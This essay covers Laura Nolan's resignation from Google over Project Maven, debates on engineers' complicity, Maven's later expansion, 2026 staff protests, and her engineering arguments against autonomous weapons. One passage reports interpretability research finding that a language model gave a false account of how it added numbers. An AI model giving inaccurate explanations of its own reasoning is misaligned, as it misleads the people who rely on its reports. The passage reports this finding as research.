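# Laura Nolan's resignation from Google over Project Maven and case against autonomous weapons

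## Project Maven and Nolan's departure from Google

Laura Nolan is an Irish software engineer who left Google in June 2018 in protest at its work on Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used artificial intelligence (AI) to analyse drone video. She later joined the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and spoke at United Nations meetings in favour of a treaty on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select targets and apply force without a specific human decision to attack. She holds that engineers who run a company's shared computer systems bear some responsibility for what the company does with them, that nobody can make software safe enough to choose whom to attack, and that international law should therefore keep people in control of that choice. Her argument about responsibility grew directly out of her last months at Google. Press accounts of those months differ on several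 points, including how long she had worked there and what the company had asked her to do.

### What Maven did with drone footage

By 2017 the US military was recording far more drone video than it could watch. Allen (2017) wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that a team of analysts working around the clock got through only a fraction of what one drone's sensors produced, and that much of their job was counting cars or people on a screen and typing the totals into a spreadsheet or slide. Most of the footage disappeared without anyone looking at it, though it could be very valuable. When a roadside bomb went off in Iraq, for example, analysts could rewind the video to see who had planted it and where they had come from.

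Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up Maven on 26 April 2017 to automate part of this labour. In the founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), Work called for software that would detect and classify objects in drone video and raise alerts, at first for the campaign against the Islamic State group (ISIS). In a talk reported in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine officer who led the team, said that the software was to recognise 38 classes of object and that the hope was for one analyst eventually to do two or three times as much work as before.

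Project Maven used ordinary machine learning. People labelled images by hand, more than 150,000 for the first data sets by Allen's count. Engineers then used these images to train a neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) to find the same kinds of object in new footage. The first algorithms reached analysts supporting missions against ISIS in early December 2017.

Google had joined in September of that year, on an 18-month contract. It worked through another firm, ECS Federal, under terms that barred press releases without both sides' consent. Internal documents in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) describe the core of Google's task as "detection, classification, and (limited) tracking of certain classes of objects", along with work on the user interface. In October 2017 a Google team visited Beale Air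 Force Base in California to meet the analysts who would start testing its product in June 2018. Maven had several other contractors, and the June 2018 test date suggests that they supplied most of the algorithms in use by December 2017.

Nolan's description of the system is more alarming. In an interview with the Internet Health Report (2022), a Mozilla publication, she spoke of tracking everyone in an area in near real time, with an interface that would let an analyst click on a house and see a timeline of its inhabitants' interactions. The leaked documents do not go that far, though they mention "more challenging use-cases" that Google was considering for its customer. Nolan said that people "were talking about" building the interface, so the two accounts are consistent if hers describes where the project was heading. Her account is weaker evidence of what Google had delivered by the time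 she left.

On either description, Maven was a targeting support system, software that finds or proposes targets while a person decides whether to attack. Cukor told his audience that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". Maven was not an autonomous weapon, which Nolan's *Why tech workers should oppose Killer Robots* defines as one that "can strike without a direct human decision to attack".

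Maven and autonomous weapons are still related, because a weapon that picks its own targets from video needs software that can recognise objects in video. Castelino (2018), in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, warned that Google's work could help set the stage for fully autonomous drone strikes. But someone who thinks a human must check the software's output could accept Maven and still want autonomous weapons banned. Nolan objects to both. She resigned in protest against surveillance that fed human decisions to kill, but her departure is easily misread as a protest against autonomous weapons because her later campaign has mainly concerned them.

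### Nolan's job and the air-gapped data centres

Nolan was a site reliability engineer, someone who keeps large software systems running and studies how they fail. In *Life of An SRE*, a Google podcast, she recalled working mainly on advertising systems, data pipelines and databases, and later on the edge of Google's network, where it meets the rest of the internet. *Laura Nolan*, a biography published by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an expert group she joined after leaving Google, lists her rank as Staff Site Reliability Engineer. By late 2017 she was technical lead of a team that looked after part of Google's cloud infrastructure.

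On the podcast, Nolan said she was at Google from 2013 to 2018, about five years. A conference biography from her time at the company, USENIX's *Laura Nolan*, gives the same starting year. The "nine years" in the introduction to the Internet Health Report interview is a mistake. The "four years" in a much-cited Guardian article doesn't really conflict with these dates, because the newspaper was counting up to 2017, when Maven entered the story.

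Nolan learned of the project in a one-to-one meeting in San Francisco in late 2017. A fellow technical lead told her that something very big was coming and that her team would have to take part. The task was to build air-gapped data centres so that Google could handle classified information. When Nolan asked why Google would take on anything so complex and expensive, she was told it was for Project Maven. Commercial cloud companies usually keep many customers' data on shared machines. Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) explained that an air gap physically separates one customer's computers from the others on a network, which security agencies want because they then know exactly where their data sits. The Sunday Business Post's *Google's Dublin workers asked to work on US drone warfare project* similarly reported that managers asked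 an Irish engineer, who later quit, to help develop a system for keeping Defense Department data classified.

Nolan's work was on infrastructure, not image recognition, and several news reports got that wrong. The Guardian's *Ex-Google worker fears 'killer robots' could cause mass atrocities* (2019) said Google recruited Nolan "to work on Project Maven". Later in the article, as reposted in full by the Lebanese Ministry of Information, the newspaper said Google had asked Nolan and others to build a system in which AI could tell people and objects apart. Business Insider, relying on the Guardian, described an engineer who "worked on" the drone project. The BBC's *Artificial intelligence*, a short introduction to a filmed interview, said Nolan discovered that her current project was for the military.

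Nolan contradicts all this in the same Guardian article. She told the paper that her expertise was in keeping systems running, and "this is what I was supposed to help Maven with". She was "not directly involved" in speeding up video recognition, but had realised that she was "still part of the kill chain", the sequence of steps from detecting a possible target to attacking it. Her own words deserve more weight than the reporter's paraphrase, particularly since they make her role smaller. They don't show whether she did any of the air-gap work before she left.

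Google maintained that its Maven contract covered only unclassified images, which does not explain why it needed data centres for classified ones. The company was probably seeking military work beyond Maven. In the leaked emails, a member of its defence sales team put Google's share of the deal at $15 million over 18 months, expected the programme's budget to grow to $250 million a year, and called the Pentagon's fast-tracking of Google's cloud security certification "priceless". Colleagues linked Maven to the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Bloomberg reported that Google might struggle to win parts of JEDI without an air gap. Nolan also came to think that the executives' goal was JEDI. If so, the system her team was to help build would have supported much more military work than the analysis of drone video.

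### The protest and the resignation

Nolan knew about Maven well before most of her colleagues. Bloomberg found that most staff outside the cloud division did not hear of the contract until February 2018, five months after Google signed it. In the meantime, she took her objections to "pretty much every senior person I could", as she put it. Other employees she spoke to found the story hard to believe.

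Early in 2018, nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build the air gap, and a senior executive, Urs Hölzle, reportedly told them it would be postponed. Bloomberg's sources would not name the engineers, and its article does not connect them with Nolan's team. According to an account on the AI Now Institute's website, an engineer, Liz Fong-Jones, wrote about Maven on an internal blog. In March, The Intercept and Gizmodo made the contract public.

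A petition to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then called on Google to cancel the contract and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". Nolan signed it. *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported that the petition had more than 3,100 signatures by 4 April. The total was close to 4,000 by mid-May and had passed 4,000 by June. Bloomberg put this at roughly 5 per cent of full-time staff, a small minority of the workforce, although the protest was large for a technology company.

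Google's defence changed little that spring. In March a spokesperson said that the software picked out images for a person to check and was "for non-offensive uses only" (Gray, 2018, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*). An April statement added that the aim was to save lives and spare people tedious work. The company also claimed that it was supplying only open-source software, which the military could keep using whether or not Google took its money. Diane Greene, who ran the cloud division, told staff that the deal was worth only $9 million. Nolan mostly remembers the leadership saying that Maven supported American troops.

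The claim about human review fits everything known about how Maven worked, but "non-offensive" is harder to defend. Cukor had said publicly that people and computers together would "increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects". *Google will not renew Pentagon contract for AI* (2018), a New York Times report that ran in the Oregon newspaper Bend Bulletin, pointed out that some drones rely on this kind of image analysis to identify human targets for missiles. Allen, who admired Maven, had similarly observed months before the protest that counting cars carries low stakes, but that the same footage can help determine whether a person is taking part in hostilities and may lawfully be attacked. Google held a debate for its staff three times in one day to cover different time zones. According to the New York Times account quoted in Boing Boing's *Leaked memos reveal the deep divisions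 within Google over Pentagon contract* (2018), Greene insisted there that Maven was not using AI for offensive purposes, and Meredith Whittaker, a Google researcher who helped lead the opposition, replied that it would be hard to set any limit on the software's eventual uses.

In mid-May Gizmodo (2018) reported that about a dozen employees were resigning over Maven, though the New York Times later wrote of "a handful". Some thought that people, not algorithms, should do work that could end in someone's death. Others complained about executives who had stopped listening, or about decisions unrelated to the military, such as Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference.

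Greene gave way on Friday 1 June. She told her division, "There will be no follow-on to Maven," according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018), though the existing contract would run until March 2019. On 7 June Google published its AI Principles, in which it promised not to build weapons, or surveillance technology "violating internationally accepted norms", and said it would keep working with governments and the military in many other areas. A day later Greene admitted in an internal note that the $9 million figure had been wrong.

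Nolan left that month, according to an October 2018 New York Times feature reprinted in the Bend Bulletin as *In tech, workers fight for transparency* (2018). In the Internet Health Report interview, she called the principles "the last straw", mainly because of how much surveillance they seemed to allow, and said she expected to be able to speak more freely outside the company.

Neither the feature nor the interview gives the date Nolan handed in her notice, so it is unclear whether she did so before or after the decision of 1 June. Taken literally, "the last straw" would mean that she decided after 7 June, by which time Google had agreed to let Maven lapse, and that she was not one of the dozen in Gizmodo's report. But that would give a senior engineer about three weeks at most to resign and leave, which is quick. Google had been promising staff a set of principles for months and had said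 in late May that they would rule out AI in weaponry, so Nolan may have known roughly what was coming and given notice earlier.

The later date is the more natural reading, and it makes "resigned over Project Maven" a slightly loose description. Many of the petition's signatories saw 1 June as a victory. Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018) quotes an email to them that began "Today was big." But they had asked for immediate cancellation, and Google still had nine months of Maven work left when Nolan resigned.

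## Responsibility for shared infrastructure and the effect of refusing

Nolan felt responsible for Maven even though her own job was only to keep systems running. Her reasons apply well beyond Maven, because many engineers at large technology companies do the same kind of work.

### The argument from shared systems

Nolan sketched the argument in *Tech Workers Now Want to Know* (2018), a New York Times feature published four months after she resigned. Its premises are that large companies build shared systems that support nearly all their products, that the engineers who run those systems usually cannot tell what their work is used for, and that anyone who keeps an organisation running contributes to what it does. The conclusion is that if the organisation does something seriously wrong, its infrastructure engineers contribute to that wrong, even if they have never heard of the project. Nolan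 called this final step her "personal feeling", so she was explaining her own decision rather than judging colleagues who stayed.

The newspaper gave the example of Colossus, a Google storage system on which Search, Maps and Gmail all depend. An engineer who makes Colossus more reliable improves all three and cannot choose to help only Gmail. The article does not say that Maven kept its files there, but if a project to analyse drone video did, the same work would help that project too, and the engineer might never know.

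This is a fair description of how Google builds things, but it fits classified work less well. Because of the air gap, the engineer who maintains the ordinary storage system does not maintain the classified one. The software would probably be much the same on both sides, and improvements would carry over, so the engineer would still contribute to the classified system, but less directly.

Nolan's own link to Maven was much closer, because she knew which project her team's data centres were for. In her remark about being "part of the kill chain", as MyTechDecisions quoted it, she added that the work "would ultimately lead to more people being targeted and killed". A data centre is not a step in a kill chain in the military sense, though the steps may all run on it. Still, she could conclude that she would be contributing without relying on a general theory of shared systems.

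There is good evidence that engineers often don't know what their work is for. Jack Poulson, a scientist who worked on Google's search engine, told the New York Times that he saw no connection between his research and Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, until he noticed Chinese on his project's list of languages. At Clarifai, a start-up that also worked on Maven, eight people built the software in a room with paper over the windows. Three sources told the newspaper that even they did not entirely realise what the project was. Clarifai disputed this and said it had briefed the team at the start.

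But ignorance usually excuses people, so the second premise counts against the conclusion. An engineer who could not have known about Maven in 2017 is hard to blame. That excuse became weaker after March 2018, when anyone at Google could read about the contract in the press, and it never applied to people who preferred not to ask. Nolan told the Internet Health Report that she wanted "more alarms, explicit rules, and laws" because developers often see only their own part of a project.

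The third premise is the most open to objection. Without some limit, it implies that the cooks in Google's canteens, the company's electricity supplier and everyone who clicks on an advertisement are contributors. Taxpayers would be more responsible than most engineers, because they funded the whole programme.

One answer is that contribution comes in degrees and is not the same as blame. A person's share of the responsibility grows with how much the project depends on their work, how much they know about it and how easily they could stop. A senior engineer who can find another job can stop more easily than a taxpayer, who risks prosecution for not paying.

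The philosopher Christopher Kutz proposed a sharper test in *Complicity* (2000). He argued that people are accountable for a group's act when they intentionally do their share of it, whether or not that share changes the result. One of his cases is the bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircrew took part that almost none of them individually made a difference. Under this test, the cook and the taxpayer bear little responsibility, because they don't intend to take part in a drone programme. The Colossus engineer also bears little responsibility, but a team that builds a data centre because Maven needs one is still responsible. Kutz's test therefore supports Nolan's decision better than it supports her general argument.

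The same dispute arose again in 2026 over Google's contracts with US immigration agencies. Google said in its defence that the agents were only using cloud services that anyone could buy. Turner (2026), a former research scientist at the company's main AI laboratory, objected in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* to Google serving those agencies at all. A company that sells the same storage to everyone has not joined each customer's project, but it knows who its large customers are and can turn them down. Most of the responsibility therefore falls on the people who sign the contracts, and less on those who maintain the storage.

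Google could also have found someone else to build its data centres. Bernard Williams's "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973) considers a similar problem through the story of George, a chemist who needs work and hears of a job in a laboratory for chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he declines, the job will go to a rival who would pursue the research with more zeal. If only results count, George should take it. Williams objected that this ignores the special responsibility people have for what they do, rather than for what others will do if they refuse.

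Nolan does not claim that she was irreplaceable. "No one individual has the power to stop a large corporation," she told the Internet Health Report. But she did have "the power to walk away and not contribute to it", and to speak about it publicly afterwards. That would be true even if Google could have hired many other engineers to replace her.

None of this shows that Maven was wrong. If the programme saved lives, then by the same reasoning the engineers who ran its storage would deserve a small share of the credit. Nolan needed an objection to the project itself, and much of hers concerned surveillance.

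### The objection to surveillance

In late 2023, on the technology podcast Screaming in the Cloud, Nolan again discussed the planned interface for viewing a household's contacts, adding that the analyst would see whom people were "in a social network with". To build a timeline of visits to even one house, a system has to track everyone in the area, because nobody can know in advance which visits will matter. Most of those people will be of no military interest. Requiring human approval for each strike may save them from a mistaken attack, but it does not stop the system from recording who visits them. Nolan thought this surveillance especially intrusive in places with no active war.

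As evidence of the harm, she cited *Living Under Drones*, a 2012 report by law clinics at Stanford and New York University on a part of Pakistan that American drones patrolled. She said people there were afraid to send their children to school, or to go to funerals and other gatherings, when drones were overhead. The report is strong evidence that drones can damage ordinary life far beyond the people they kill. It is weaker evidence about surveillance alone, because villagers also had good reason to fear the drones' missiles. It also appeared five years before Maven began, so it cannot show what automated analysis adds. Automation probably adds scale, since a shortage of analysts had until then limited how many people the military could follow.

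Google's AI Principles did not reassure Nolan. They ruled out weapons and other technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury", but she replied that the weapon is only "the tip of the spear". Behind it lies a great deal of surveillance and analysis, which was the part that interested Google. Nolan said the "internationally accepted norms" that were supposed to limit surveillance did not exist beyond what the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) wanted to do.

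Nolan overstated the legal point. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, in force since 1976, forbids arbitrary interference with a person's privacy or home. But it does not specify what a military drone may record, and the United States has long held that the covenant does not bind it outside its territory. A company that promised to respect "accepted norms" could therefore do almost anything its largest government customer considered lawful.

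Nolan was too pessimistic about what the principles would do in the short run. Turner credits them with Google's withdrawal later in 2018 from the bidding for JEDI, the contract Nolan believed the executives were after. Google also said at the time that it lacked the certification for parts of the work, so the principles may not have been the only reason.

### Maven and Google after 2018

In 2018 Nolan founded TechWontBuildIt Dublin, which ICRAC describes as an organisation for technology workers concerned about the ethics of their industry and their own work. She also gave a talk in Dublin, which Meetup's *Codes of Ethics in Technology* advertised with the question whether company principles make any difference without accountability mechanisms.

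Maven went on without Google. Palantir, a data analytics company, stepped in soon after the protest and has been the programme's main industry partner since, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank. Maven's best-known product is now the Maven Smart System, which combines drone video, satellite images, radar and other intelligence on one map. Software marks possible targets with yellow boxes. A user can pick one, compare the aircraft or other weapons within reach, and order the strike from the same screen. The version US Central Command used in 2024 drew on 179 data sources. The system merges far more information than the drone footage Google worked on, though CSIS does not describe a tool for viewing a household's contacts.

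The Maven Smart System has also grown very quickly. In May 2025, when it had about 20,000 users, the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract by $795 million (DefenseScoop, 2025). By September 2026 it had more than 100,000 users (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). A March 2026 memo made it a "program of record", which gives it stable funding. Every US combatant command already used it (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its units (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

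CSIS writes that the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, ten times as many as they could have struck before. Gregory Allen, who wrote admiringly about Maven in 2017, co-wrote the explainer, so its enthusiasm is unsurprising, but the figure bears out Nolan's prediction that Maven would lead to more targeting. It doesn't show how many people died, or how many of those targets the United States would still have struck, more slowly, with older methods.

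The protest did not stop Maven. The work went to a company with fewer qualms, much as George's job would have gone to his rival. The protest had more effect on Google than on the Pentagon. The Intercept (2018) pointed out in June 2018, on the day Greene told staff that the contract would lapse, that Google had not promised to give up military AI altogether. But its weapons pledge lasted nearly seven years. As late as March 2026, according to a New York Times report that Turner quotes, some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had dropped the 2018 contract and might back out again.

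Google removed the pledge on 4 February 2025, and its new principles no longer ruled out weapons or surveillance. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and co-wrote the announcement, later told staff that the principles had not changed, and described a test of whether benefits substantially outweigh harms. Turner objected that a principle is a commitment made in advance, and that a promise to weigh each case as it comes commits the company to nothing. He is right, and Nolan had said something similar about "accepted norms" in the original version.

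In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Beatrice Nolan (2026), who shares the engineer's surname, described the terms in the Fortune article *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. The agreement states that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but lawyers told the magazine that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. One said that Google must remove technical safeguards if they interfere with a lawful use. Because classified networks are not connected to Google's own, the company will have little means of knowing how its models are used there. Google has thus agreed to be largely in the position of its individual engineers in 2017, who could not tell what their work was for.

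### Why workers have less leverage, and who resigned in 2026

Nearly 600 Google employees signed a letter against the deal before it went through, and about a thousand had eventually signed. They argued that the only guarantee against harmful uses was "to reject any classified workloads" (quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*). Management told staff that it worked "proudly" with the military.

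Laura Nolan gave Fortune several reasons why the 2018 protest would be hard to repeat. Layoffs have made staff less secure, and companies want to move money into AI that they think may even replace engineers. Technology workers never organised effectively because employers treated them well enough that few saw the need. She said Google also learned from Maven and shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, so employees find it harder to reach one another.

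Most of Nolan's explanation is plausible, though she left in 2018 and did not see all of this herself. A DeepMind researcher told the magazine that many colleagues did not know about the deal. But Turner gathered about 250 signatures for an internal petition within a day or two, partly by writing to people who had reacted to his posts in a DeepMind discussion channel. Employees could still find each other, but they had no way to impose consequences on Google for ignoring them. Nolan's explanation for this leaves out pressure from the government. OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted similar terms. When their rival Anthropic refused, the Pentagon declared it a "supply chain risk" and told defence contractors to stop using its products. In 2018, Google's executives had faced angry staff but no comparable threat from the government.

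At least three people resigned over the military work, for reasons that only partly overlap. René Mayrhofer, a director of security for the Android operating system, wrote in a farewell note dated 18 May that the classified agreement had made leaving "unavoidable". He also accused management of quietly dropping its goal of becoming carbon-neutral, according to the note, which Business Insider obtained (*A Google Director Quit Over the Company's Pentagon AI Deal*, 2026). His case comes closest to Nolan's general argument, because he worked on phone security and left over something another part of the company sold.

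Turner began campaigning in January 2026, angry about Google's services to immigration agencies after federal officers shot two people dead. A month later he extended the campaign to the Pentagon deal. He did not oppose all military work, or even all classified work. He drafted a 25-page framework that would have allowed uses such as missile defence and ruled out autonomous targeting without human control. He left after Google signed the deal without any binding limits.

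Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer in London who had started out on software for electricity grids, went further than either of them. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she objected to Google's military contracts with both Israel and the United States. She wrote in her October resignation letter that racing to deploy AI agents in present conditions would "definitely be a net evil". Better contract terms, which might have kept Turner at Google, would not have satisfied her.

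Turner thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but that it might listen to ten people it could hardly replace, or even to one. His hopes rested on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had pledged in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Dean publicly backed Anthropic in court but was still at Google when the essay appeared in July. Dean left within weeks, but Turner knew of no public evidence that the Pentagon deal was the reason, so the plan was never properly tested.

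### The case for working with the military

Someone who thinks Google should have stayed in Maven can accept everything Nolan says about shared responsibility and still deny that the work was wrong. Armed forces will go on fighting whether or not software companies help them, and they do less harm when they understand what they are looking at. Drew Cukor, Maven's first director, said in 2026 that before such systems existed, analysts spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Analysts can use some of the time saved to check whether a building is a school. The Maven Smart System also lets commanders see where civilians are before they choose a weapon.

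Refusing can also be criticised on democratic grounds, because voters can remove a government that fights badly or unjustly but cannot remove a technology company's staff. If engineers may block lawful defence work they disapprove of, engineers with much worse motives may do the same to other public services. Hassabis adds that AI companies need to work with governments for democratic values to prevail over authoritarian ones. On this view, scrupulous people who stay can still influence what their company agrees to.

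Supporters of the claim about civilians have not produced the evidence it needs. CSIS asserts that the system speeds up decisions without losing rigour, but its figures measure speed and staffing. In exercises, about 20 people matched a targeting team from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000. An army can use the time it saves to take more care over each target or to attack more of them, and the first day in Iran suggests that a good part of it went to attacking more. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reported in November that the company was now stressing civilian protection, with a divided Washington in mind. That emphasis reflects what Palantir thinks will sell and is not evidence of how many civilians its software has saved.

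The democratic argument is better, but it mainly applies to employees who want to decide for everyone. The 2018 petitioners, who asked Google to renounce all "warfare technology", have to answer it. It does not defeat Nolan's modest claim, because someone who leaves and explains why has not vetoed anything, and a democracy that relies on volunteers to build its weapons has to accept that some people will refuse.

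Attempts to influence these decisions from within have had mixed results. Hassabis was in a position to influence Google's classified deal when the company negotiated it, but the deal contained no binding limits. Turner also notes, however, that Google apparently dropped a bid for a drone contract after an ethics review. Anthropic had more leverage than any protester, because its Claude models ran the language features of the Maven Smart System and the Pentagon had no quick substitute. Anthropic used this leverage to defend its restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded by lining up other suppliers, and its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said it would "never again" depend on a single model.

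## Why Nolan thinks software should not choose targets

Nolan's case against autonomous weapons applies whichever company supplies the software. She set it out in August 2019 in *Why tech workers should oppose Killer Robots*. She agreed with the ethical, political and legal objections others had made, but her own were about engineering. She argued that testing cannot find every bug, attackers can break into any computer, cameras and other sensors are easy to fool, and AI does badly in conditions its training did not cover. She concluded that engineers could already build a robot that kills, but not one that is safe and reliably follows the laws of war.

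### Bugs and the limits of testing

A program's state is all the data it holds at a given moment, and each extra variable multiplies the number of possible states. Thirty independent yes/no variables have 2³⁰ combinations, or about 1.07 billion. A tester checking a thousand a second would need 12 days. Ten more variables would increase that to about 35 years, and real programs have far more variables than that. Testers therefore usually test only a sample of what a freshly started program can do, so they learn little about how it will behave after running for weeks.

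In 1991, this problem led to the deaths of 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A Patriot missile-defence battery had been running continuously for so long that its tracking had become less precise, and it failed to stop an Iraqi missile. *Machine Failing*, a study of military accidents in the Texas National Security Review, points out that specialists already knew about the error and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to run the computer for so long without restarting it. The study argues that closer contact between programmers and soldiers during development prevents many such accidents. Dhahran therefore illustrates Nolan's point about state but is poor evidence that such failures are inevitable.

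Engineers can also sometimes prove that a program behaves correctly in every state, which makes exhaustive testing unnecessary. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system core, did this in 2009, and a US military research programme later installed it in an unmanned helicopter. Hackers working for the programme started with control of the helicopter's camera software but could not reach the systems that flew it. But a proof shows only that a program meets its written specification, and while an engineer can specify exactly that camera software must never alter the flight controls, nobody can yet define with the same precision what a civilian looks like through a camera.

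Nolan also wrote that research on safety-critical autonomous systems was "in its infancy" and that the problem might be unsolvable. Driverless cars have since given good reason to doubt this. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, a driverless taxi company with the same parent as Google, reported on 56.7 million miles driven by its cars with nobody at the wheel. The cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than the study's benchmark for human drivers. Although the study is Waymo's own, the company has to report its crashes to a federal regulator, so outsiders can check much of the count. Waymo achieved this without testing every state of its software, so having too many states to test does not by itself make a machine too dangerous to use.

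The same cars also illustrate Nolan's worry about unfamiliar conditions. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses, and the school district in Austin, Texas, reported more cases after a first fix. Later that month a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and many of the cars stopped in the road. A weapon could similarly hold its fire when unsure, but an enemy could then disable it by confusing it. Waymo also finds out about nearly all its crashes, whereas a drone's maker may never learn whether someone the drone killed was a fighter, which would make such mistakes harder to reduce.

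### Hacking, deception and unexplained decisions

Nolan wrote that nobody has ever built a computer system that cannot be hacked, even an air-gapped one. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, for example, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant that was cut off from the internet. In 2009 it emerged that insurgents in Iraq had used $26 software to record video from American drones, though they could not fly the aircraft. Her claim is too sweeping to check, and the helicopter experiment shows that good engineering can make an attack much harder.

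Nolan argues that attackers might change an autonomous weapon's behaviour without anyone noticing, because nobody controls it directly. Autonomy can also make hacking harder, since a drone that needs no radio link can do without an antenna, which is the easiest way to hack it. But without an antenna, the drone cannot be called back by its own side.

An enemy may be able to fool an autonomous weapon without hacking it. In 2017 Anish Athalye and colleagues at MIT made a plastic turtle that an image-recognition program labelled a rifle from almost every angle. Engineers have since made such tricks harder, partly by training programs on them. Soldiers are easy to fool too, which is why armies have long used camouflage and inflatable tanks, but a trick that works on one copy of a program will probably work on every copy.

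Nolan thought the problem was worse because modern AI could not give reasons that people understand, and said that research into explaining its decisions had made no real progress. There has been some progress since. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the steps by which a language model reached its answers. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, the model first identified Texas and then Austin. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also found that when the model explained how it had added two numbers, it described the method children learn at school, although it had used a different one. A weapon could likewise give a plausible but false explanation for choosing a target.

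Nathan Wood, who writes on the ethics of war, doubts that explanations are necessary. In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, he notes that military assault dogs and soldiers can be highly reliable even though nobody can see inside their minds. He is right that people can trust something they cannot explain if it has a good enough record, but new software has no such record, and an update can suddenly change its behaviour.

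### Radar signals, hunters and surrender

Nolan's best-known examples are hypothetical. In her 2019 interview with the Guardian, which the Daily Express reported in *AI apocalypse*, she imagined weapons picking up unexpected radar signals in an area they were searching. She did not say what they would do next, but a weapon that targets enemy radars might attack a civilian airport's radar.

Wood discusses an existing weapon of this kind, the anti-radiation missile. It generally homes in on the strongest radio source in its field of view and cannot tell a military source from a civilian one. If it hits a civilian transmitter, he argues, it has behaved as anyone who understood it would predict, and the fault lies with whoever fired it there. His argument works well for a missile that flies for a few minutes towards a place someone has just studied. It works less well for a weapon that searches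 for hours, because the person who launches it cannot know what will be transmitting by then.

Nolan also described a group of armed men who look like insurgents but are out hunting for food, and asked how a machine could tell an 18-year-old fighter from an 18-year-old hunting rabbits. A soldier watching the same video might not know either, but could wait or ask someone who knows the area. In *Laura*, an interview for her campaign, Stop Killer Robots, she said that software is "very poor" at work involving any ambiguity. That general claim is now outdated, since the large AI models of 2026 routinely make sense of vague instructions and unfamiliar pictures. But the best of them run in data centres, and a drone without a radio link can use only the small computer it carries.

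In a 2021 webinar, Nolan said that a programmer can tell a machine not to attack people who raise their arms in surrender, but some people cannot raise them because they are injured or tied up (*Why AI-controlled weapons are a bad idea*, The Ploughshares Monitor, 2021). The law already covers most such cases. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2026) quotes the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, is in the enemy's power, or is too badly wounded to defend themselves, as long as they do nothing hostile and do not try to escape. A captive with bound hands is in the enemy's power, and a badly wounded soldier does not have to signal anything, but someone who is hurt and still fighting remains a lawful target.

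The hard part is recognising whether the person on camera is still able to fight or has surrendered. Wood accepts that a weapon must either be able to tell the difference or have limits that stop it from attacking unless the enemy is clearly still able to fight. In 2023 a Russian soldier near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine surrendered to a Ukrainian drone by pleading with his hands, and its operators dropped a note telling him to follow it. He survived because people were watching the video and understood his gestures, which no rule had listed.

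Wood also suggests that fully autonomous drones might be allowed to clear an enemy trench, within a small area and a short time, because an army may shell the same trench without further judgements. That seems fair while everyone in the trench is fighting. But a drone with a camera can detect a man trying to surrender, which an artillery shell cannot do, so the drone's makers have less excuse for ignoring him.

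### Large numbers of machines and "flash war"

Nolan told the Guardian that the likelihood of a disaster is "in proportion to" the number of autonomous weapons in an area. This is roughly true if the weapons fail rarely and independently. If each machine has a one in 1,000 chance of going wrong on a mission, ten machines have about a 1 per cent chance of at least one failure, and 100 have about a 10 per cent chance. If the machines can also disrupt one another, the danger may grow faster than their number, because ten machines form 45 pairs and 100 form 4,950.

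Machines that run the same software can also fail together. Google's handbook for Nolan's profession, *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), describes a program that received an empty list of computers to erase and treated it as a list of all of them. Within minutes it erased every machine in the network Google used to deliver content from places close to its users. Google had enough spare capacity elsewhere that hardly anyone noticed. An army could not absorb a similar mistake by armed drones as easily, though it could limit the damage by sending fewer at a time or running different software on different drones.

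She also warned that autonomous weapons could accidentally start a "flash war", according to Computing's *Autonomous weapons could 'accidentally' start the next world war, warns ex-Google engineer*. The term comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another's sales and American share prices plunged and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. Even if every program works as intended, a flash war might begin when one country's drone strays across a border. The other country's air defences shoot it down, the remaining drones detect an attack and strike the launcher, and missiles are in the air before any officer has worked out what happened.

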